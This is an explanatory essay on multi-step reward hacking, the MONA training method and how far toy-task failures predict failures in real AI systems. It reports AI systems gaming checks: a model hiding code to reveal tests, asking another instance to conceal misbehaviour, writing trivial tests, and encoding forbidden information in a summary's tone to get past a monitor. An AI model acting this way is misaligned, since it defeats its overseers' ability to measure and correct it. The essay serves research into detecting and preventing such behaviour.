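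To separate a model's ability to find exploits from its tendency to use them, an evaluator can first ask it to look for exploits and record how often it succeeds. The evaluator can then repeat the tasks with ordinary instructions and record how often the model uses an exploit it has shown it can find. The two rates can differ widely. For example, the Qwen3 models that EleutherAI trained barely learned exploits without a prompt to look for them. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

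A fall in detected cheating could also mean that a model hides it better. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, but wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions. One partial check is to include tasks where a high score is impossible without cheating, so that a high score exposes the cheating even if the model conceals its method.

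## Reward hacking over several steps

GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal METR's tests. This could raise its score only later, once the model knew what the tests contained. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. The agent gets a high return from a strategy the designer does not want, and at least two of the strategy's steps are necessary for that return, though neither is enough alone. Boat Race requires no such preparation, because the agent is rewarded as soon as it steps onto an arrow tile.

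Researchers at Google DeepMind tested one remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), on a tabular agent, a small neural network and a language model. MONA trains the agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be later.

### Camera Dropbox

In the Camera Dropbox gridworld, a four-by-four grid with two boxes, the designer wants the agent to push one box into a hole. The hole is in the bottom left corner, and a camera at the other end of the bottom row points at it. The episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

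The proxy reward is 1 for each box, minus 0.01 per step, and episodes last at most 50 steps. The true objective gives 1 for the first box but subtracts 1 for the second. If the honest plan takes 8 steps and the plan that blocks the camera takes 20, the totals are as follows:

| Plan | Proxy reward | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Block the camera, then push in both | 1.80 | −0.20 |

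Any two-box plan that fits in an episode earns at least 1.5, while a one-box plan earns less than 1. The proxy reward therefore favours blocking the camera whenever the agent has time to finish.

The tabular agent uses value iteration, which computes values from the rules of the task instead of learning them from experience:

V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ]

The values start at 0, and each pass through the table extends the agent's lookahead by one step. In the example, an agent without an overseer needs 8 steps of lookahead to account for the first box and 20 to account for the benefit of blocking the camera. With at least 8 steps but fewer than 20, it would do what the designer wants. Farquhar and colleagues found the same progression. As they increased the lookahead, the agent first failed at the task, then pushed in one box, and finally blocked the camera. The change was gradual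 because episodes began from many different positions.

Both plans took more steps on larger grids, but the pattern was the same. When the boxes were partly transparent, so that the agent needed two or three to block the camera, longer lookahead remained safe. In a real task, though, a designer would rarely know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

### The term that MONA removes

An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest value of

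r(s, a) + V(s′)

where V(s′) is the sum of all the rewards it expects afterwards. MONA replaces that sum with the overseer's approval, A:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

In the grid, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that performs the intended task perfectly. A(s, a) is the return that this policy would get on the true objective after the agent's action. Suppose the agent's first step leads either towards the hole or towards blocking the camera, and the second choice leaves the honest plan 9 steps from completion instead of 7. If the ordinary agent finishes whichever plan it starts, the two methods value the choices like this:

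| First step | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Towards pushing in one box | −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92 | −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92 |
| Towards blocking the camera | −0.01 + 1.81 = 1.80 | −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90 |

The immediate reward is the same in all four cases, so blocking was attractive only because of the later reward of 1.81, which MONA leaves out. MONA therefore removes the incentive to set up the exploit, but an agent that happened to be one push away from scoring a second box would still make that push, because it earns an immediate reward of 1. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

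In this example, MONA favours the honest step by only 0.02, so small errors in the approval could reverse the choice. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed longer lookahead to perform well. When those errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, 45 times the margin in this example, the agent blocked the camera more than an agent with no approval.

### The same grid with a neural network

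To use MONA with a policy-gradient method, the researchers split each episode into single steps. Each action then receives credit only for its own reward and approval, not for the whole return as in REINFORCE. They trained a small network in this way with PPO, averaging the results over ten runs. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the original team released:

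| Behaviour | Ordinary PPO | PPO with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm what the released data contain, but they are not an independent training run.

MONA can reverse an exploit that the agent has already learned, at least when the approval is accurate. To check whether MONA had worked only because its agents never discovered the exploit, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a network that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

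### A language model that writes its own tests

In the two-step language-model version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code to pass them. A frozen copy of Gemini scores the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but it is not instructed to check whether they cover the problem. The code's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character. The true objective is performance on tests that the model does not see.

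The researchers trained the model on 649 problems with a policy-gradient method. Ordinary training gave the test-writing step credit for the score that the code later received. After about 500 updates, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. Later it converged on code that always returned a constant.

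The size of the rewards partly explains this. Test quality counted for only a tenth as much as the code's score, and trivial tests could still be correct. A typical program lost between 0.2 and 1.0 for its length, while a function that returns its input would lose about 0.07. Code written for easy tests was therefore more likely to pass and had a smaller length penalty.

Over ten runs with each method, ordinary training achieved a higher proxy reward, but MONA achieved a higher true score. Both methods used the same scores for tests and code, but MONA did not credit the tests with the code's later success, so it did not reward the model for making them easy. Harder tests also made the code's score a better measure of whether the program worked.

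Gemini had already trained heavily on similar problems and had little left to learn, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a "bad programmer". Ordinary training produced the exploit even without this instruction, but the model improved under MONA only with it.

Filan (2025) interviewed the paper's co-author David Lindner for a podcast and asked why MONA avoided trivial tests. If the rater rewarded only correctness, a trivial test would score as well as a thorough one, and the choice between them would depend on the model's existing habits. Lindner replied that the rater probably also favoured more comprehensive tests. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Both methods used the same rater, so the objection does not undermine the comparison between them, but MONA may do worse with an overseer who cannot tell thorough tests from trivial ones.

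MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. The model sometimes wrote code that listed each test input with its expected answer. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this.

### Information hidden in a summary

In a second language-model experiment, Gemini summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to approve it. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, but a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

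The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in the tone, they think because it tended not to mention nationality even before training. A pretrained prior can therefore influence the form an exploit takes, even when a more direct form would earn more reward.

### Designed incentives

The failure persisted in all three kinds of agent because a later reward gave each one a reason to prepare for it. The tabular agent calculated the exploit from the rules, while the language model had to come across it while sampling. This mechanism does not require bootstrapping, since GRPO would also credit the tests with the code's success if one attempt covered both steps.

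These experiments cannot show how often such failures arise in ordinary training, because the researchers built the incentive into every task. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make reward hacking appear and be easy to observe. When a reader asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being exploitable, the team replied that they had tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to make multi-step reinforcement learning work on language models. Both language-model tasks have only two steps, so the evidence about longer plans comes from the grid.

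An incentive to reward hack did not always lead to reward hacking. In another experiment, two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by agreeing who would win each one at a very low price. They tried this during training, sometimes signalling through the size of their opening bids, and their reward rose when they did. But they eventually returned to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA also did. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the long episodes and simultaneous updates to several agents made learning difficult, so a better training method might have produced the exploit.

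### The approver's foresight

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. If the overseer calculated approval from the proxy reward that the agent would eventually earn, it would reintroduce the future reward that MONA leaves out. In the camera example, the approval for blocking would be 1.81, and an agent trained with MONA would learn the same exploit as one trained in the ordinary way.

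The researchers observed a less extreme version in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as approval, instead of asking a rater to judge the summary. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality again affected the decisions. Approval is safe only if it reflects whether a step seems sensible to the overseer and doesn't depend on what happens after it.

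Better prediction can therefore make an overseer less safe. Filan points out that the danger arises when an overseer foresees the high reward but not the cheating behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward will not approve the preparation for it, and neither will one who foresees both. Lindner thinks a person is unlikely to foresee only the reward, but agrees that a prediction market could put an overseer in that position. In the loan task, for instance, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why.

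Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and another the probability of hacking, and the difference between them served as approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

That run lasted 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe. This overseer also had to learn from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack.

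### Lost performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less proxy reward than one trained ordinarily, because MONA does not maximise the total reward across steps. In the programming task this was an advantage, since the extra reward from ordinary training came from trivial tests. When the reward is accurate, the agent may miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand.

Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 initially looked like a mistake to top players, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have learned it. Filan is less sure, because commentators found the move strange but did not dismiss it once they had seen it. He suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. Go would suit this test because winning is both the reward and the true objective, so any drop in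 performance would be a real disadvantage of MONA.

The paper proves that MONA can do more than imitate an expert. If the approval for each action equals the return an expert would get by taking over afterwards, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. It can improve on the expert's choice at every step, as long as the expert could make good use of the resulting position. The guarantee assumes that the approval values are exact, and it applies to the reward used to calculate them.

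In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on current systems, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer did not trust the monitor to catch them all.

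## What a small-task failure shows about a real system

The MONA experiments show that agents can learn multi-step reward hacking, but not how often they would. A small task can support four different claims about a failure, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The failure is possible | One clear example in the kind of agent the claim is about |
| A particular mechanism produces it | A comparison in which removing the mechanism removes the failure |
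| It will occur in a given real system | Evidence that the system has the mechanism, that its tasks create the right conditions, and that nothing else prevents the failure |
| It will occur often | Failure rates on tasks sampled from the system's actual use |

Sutton and Barto's task with two decision points shows that Q-learning can prefer a losing option because it overestimates action values. Double Q-learning nearly removes the problem in that task, which is good evidence about the mechanism. Neither result is a reason to expect overestimation in a language model trained with GRPO, because GRPO does not take a maximum over value estimates. DQN played Pong optimally despite overestimating action values, so the bias may only sometimes do damage, even when it is always present.

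Failure rates from small tasks are an especially poor guide to how often a real system will fail, because the designer puts the agent in the relevant situation every time. Suppose an agent fails in 30% of toy episodes, and the same situation arises in one real task out of 10,000. If the agent behaves the same way there, it will fail in 3 tasks out of 100,000. A single user might never see this, but a service that handles a million tasks a day would have about 30 failures daily.

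### How much a toy result changes the odds

Whether a toy failure is evidence about a given real system depends on how likely the toy failure would be if the real system were safe. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent fails the toy task with probability 0.9 if the real system would fail, and 0.6 if it would not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

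A failure in the toy task was likely whether or not the real system would fail, so it should raise the estimated chance of a real failure only a little. Someone who thought the real system had a 20% chance of failing (odds of 0.25) should now put it at about 27% (odds of 0.375).

The same calculation works for a passed test, using the probabilities of passing. These are three invented cases:

| Toy task | Chance of toy failure if the real system would fail | Chance if it would not | A failure multiplies the odds by | A pass multiplies the odds by |
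|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Adjusted until an agent fails it | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| Leaves out most of what causes the failure | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.95 |

If researchers keep adjusting a task until an agent fails it, they will nearly always succeed, whatever the real system is like. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the failure is little evidence about the real system. It can still refute the claim that such agents could never behave this way.

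A passed test provides little reassurance if an agent with the failure would probably pass too. In the last row, a pass lowers the estimated chance that the real system has the failure only from 20% to 19%. In the first row, a pass would lower it from 20% to about 6%, because the toy task usually catches the failure when the real system has it. Short benchmarks may miss what a model does with long-term goals, repeated interactions, conflicting instructions or tools, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. An agent can also pass by accident, like the Qwen model that misread the interruption tile.

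Ten independent failures in gridworlds, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds that a real system has the failure by about 58. But if the failure is caused by a simplification that all ten gridworlds share, the ten results together provide little more evidence than one.

### What small experiments have predicted

Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that small tasks are useful because they can test abilities such as memory and exploration separately, much as programmers test the parts of a program before running the whole. This argument does not require the tasks to resemble real ones. Their collection, bsuite, also varies the size of each task to show how an agent's performance changes as the task gets harder. A full test of DQN on bsuite cost less than $6 in 2019.

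In bsuite's memory task, the agent sees one of two signals at the first step and has to repeat it N steps later. An A2C agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did well up to N = 30 but no better than chance beyond that, because its training passed error signals back through only 30 steps. A large benchmark that mixed memory with many other skills would probably not have revealed such a precise limit. Still, Osband and colleagues present bsuite as a complement to large-scale tests, not a replacement.

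*Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) tested more directly whether small tasks lead to the same conclusions as large ones. The original Rainbow study added six improvements to DQN and evaluated them on 57 Atari games, which took roughly 34,200 GPU hours. *Revisiting Rainbow* repeated the comparison on four simple control tasks, where each run took at most two hours, and on five simplified games from MinAtar.

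As on Atari, combining all the improvements produced the best agent on the small tasks, but the results for individual improvements matched less well. One improvement makes the agent learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. Adding it to DQN made performance worse on some of the small tasks, unlike on Atari. Safety arguments usually concern one particular mechanism, so they depend on the kind of result that transferred less reliably here.

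### Sudden changes with scale

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues in *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of posts, that larger systems often behave in qualitatively new ways, so trends seen in smaller ones may not hold. One of the posts, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, describes networks that learned small mathematical datasets. After 1,000 training steps, they were perfect on the training examples but almost always wrong on new ones, and after a million they were nearly perfect on both. An experimenter who stopped at 10,000 steps might have concluded that such networks could only memorise.

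Some apparent jumps come from how researchers measure performance. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reports that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that sudden gains in language models' abilities disappeared under other metrics. For example, suppose token errors are independent and an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. Raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 95% then raises the share of correct answers from 11% to 60%.

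This reply is less reassuring about safety than about forecasting test scores. If a cyberattack needs ten successful steps, the harm does appear suddenly, even when skill at each step improves gradually. A smooth measure would give warning only if someone were already tracking it.

Steinhardt also argues that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far despite such changes. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny alterations to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. As far as Steinhardt knew when he wrote, every later neural network had the same weakness, although networks had changed a great deal. He also points to biologists whose discoveries from studying viruses that infect bacteria applied to far more complex organisms, although some of their colleagues had doubted that anything so simple could be informative.

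One objection is that those biologists already knew enough about humans to check which findings carried over. Someone who had studied only bacteria might have concluded that humans reproduce by dividing in two. Steinhardt accepts that a finding generalises because of some underlying mechanism, which people often recognise only afterwards. His examples are therefore a good reason to run small experiments, but a weaker reason to trust any particular prediction from them.

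### External validity and idealised models

Whether a result from one setting holds in another is known in the philosophy of science as the problem of external validity. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel proposes comparing a model with the system it represents only at those stages of the mechanism where the two are likely to differ. His proposal answers the objection that a researcher who knew the system well enough to judge the resemblance would no longer need the model. For instance, to find out whether overestimation will occur in a large agent, a researcher can check whether its training targets favour upward errors, without reproducing the rest of the agent.

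Failures in small reinforcement-learning tasks can also depend on the simplifications used to build them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that many economic models have this problem, because their results depend on the extra assumptions that make the models solvable. By contrast, an experimenter who removes friction from a slope can isolate the effect of gravity, which still acts when friction returns. In reinforcement learning, the divergence in the two-state example disappeared when van Hasselt and his co-authors added one more parameter, so it depended partly on how little the agent could represent.

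Irpan (2018) warns in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that a result may not hold even when someone repeats the same small experiment. He trained an agent to balance a pendulum, a task with three input numbers and one action. Three of ten runs failed, although they differed only in their random seed. With a failure rate of 30%, five runs would all succeed about 17% of the time, so a study with only five runs could miss the problem.

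Inferences from large agents to small ones can also fail, and Irpan says he is not confident that his criticisms of deep reinforcement learning apply to smaller problems. But he also defends starting with the smallest demonstration and extending it later. He describes a colleague's agent that learned to leave a room immediately because leaving ended the episode, and staying usually brought negative rewards. Çağatan and Zhao's language models later learned to drown in Island Navigation for the same reason.

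### Model organisms of misalignment

Since 2023, much of this debate has been about model organisms, which are language models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result. The name comes from the animals that biologists breed for experiments. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares this work to studying a disease in mice.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic, places these experiments on a spectrum. At one end, researchers do whatever is necessary to produce the behaviour, which shows only that it is possible. At the other, the behaviour appears in realistic training despite the developers' efforts to prevent it, which is evidence about how likely it is. The proposal suggests measuring how far a failure is from arising in practice by how much unrealistic steering it takes to produce it.

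One commenter on the proposal argued that the amount of training needed to make a bad policy as likely as a good one measures how strongly the model initially favoured the good one. Another largely agreed, but objected that the proposal's experiments involve a lot of "spoonfeeding" and so reveal little about what a model would do unaided. Researchers could partly meet this objection by recording how much training each model needed and comparing the amounts, because reporting only the final behaviour leaves out most of the information.

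Model organisms sometimes misbehave in ways that nobody trained them to. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues study models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code. Experts surveyed before the original result came out found this outcome highly unexpected. The researchers had chosen only the narrow behaviour, so the experiment could easily have turned out differently. That makes it more informative than a demonstration in which the model learns exactly what its trainers rewarded.

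Researchers also use model organisms to test tools that look inside a model for hidden behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, across 61 small models. They adjusted their seven training methods so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the tools still revealed the habit much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed it into ordinary training data, which is closer to how an unintended habit would arise. A tool that works on a standard model organism may therefore miss the same behaviour in a real system.

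Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that a damaged model can have the opposite effect, making a tool look worse. Two of the models they compared showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, revealed more signs of the behaviour in the fluent model. Across 19 models, the tool's success had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a general-knowledge test. Unrealistic training can therefore make a tool look either better or worse than it would be in practice. All eleven earlier studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed measured the planted behaviour, but none fully reported how well the model could still hold a conversation.

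These criticisms mainly affect conclusions about detection tools. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, criticises claims about the misbehaviour itself. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes until Herb Terrace systematically recorded a chimpanzee called Nim. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs, and his famous 16-sign "sentence" was just a repeated request for an orange.

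Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research needs control conditions and a clear account of the less interesting explanations. In one experiment they discuss, the prompt told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs". If the model then disables an oversight mechanism, that result would show that it can do so, but not whether it would under ordinary instructions. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

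### Tests of transfer

Researchers can make a small result more informative by changing one thing at a time between the small task and the real system. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of its five misaligned models with a control trained on the same prompts but with well-behaved answers, so any difference between the two models should come from the answers, not the extra training. Pharos allows a similar comparison because it can change how the agent sees a task without changing the task.

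Testing one change at a time can miss failures that need a combination. The deadly triad causes divergence only when all three parts are present, so an experimenter who added each part separately to a safe agent would never see the values diverge. Shared parameters, token-level actions and a pretrained prior can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Not all of them make sense, but testing a few would help show whether these features interact.

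It also matters whether the larger agent fails through the same mechanism, since similar scores can have different causes. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time. Either one shared mechanism or three separate ones could produce these rates. To test a proposed mechanism, a researcher can change it and see whether the failure changes as expected. For example, if the 30-step training window explains the memory limit in bsuite, a 60-step window should let the agent remember for longer.

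Repeating an experiment at several model sizes reduces the risk of drawing conclusions from an unrepresentative size. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was weak in a model with 4 billion parameters, so the researchers used models with 8 and 20 billion. If they had tested only the smallest model, they might have concluded that there was little misalignment to suppress. A failure that grows steadily over several sizes is better evidence about a larger model than a single measurement, although the trend could still change suddenly beyond the largest size tested.

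The most demanding test is to predict the larger result before running the experiment. Obando-Ceron and Castro already knew the Atari results when they repeated the Rainbow comparison, so the agreement they found is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Another of their experiments came closer to this test. On all their small tasks, DQN learned much better when training minimised the squared error instead of the usual Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight. They then compared the two losses on 60 Atari games. Because their small experiments had used a newer optimiser, Adam, they tried each loss with both Adam and the original DQN optimiser. They report that squared error with Adam improved on Huber loss with the original optimiser.

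A useful prediction about a safety failure would name the system, the conditions and the result that would show the prediction was wrong. For example, one might predict that GRPO will make an exploit more common if the exploit earns more proxy reward than honest work and already appears in at least 1% of attempts. If an exploit that began at 1% stayed there after enough training for the model to learn it, the prediction would be wrong. A record of such predictions, including the wrong ones, would give a basis for estimating the probabilities in the likelihood ratio, which are otherwise guesses.
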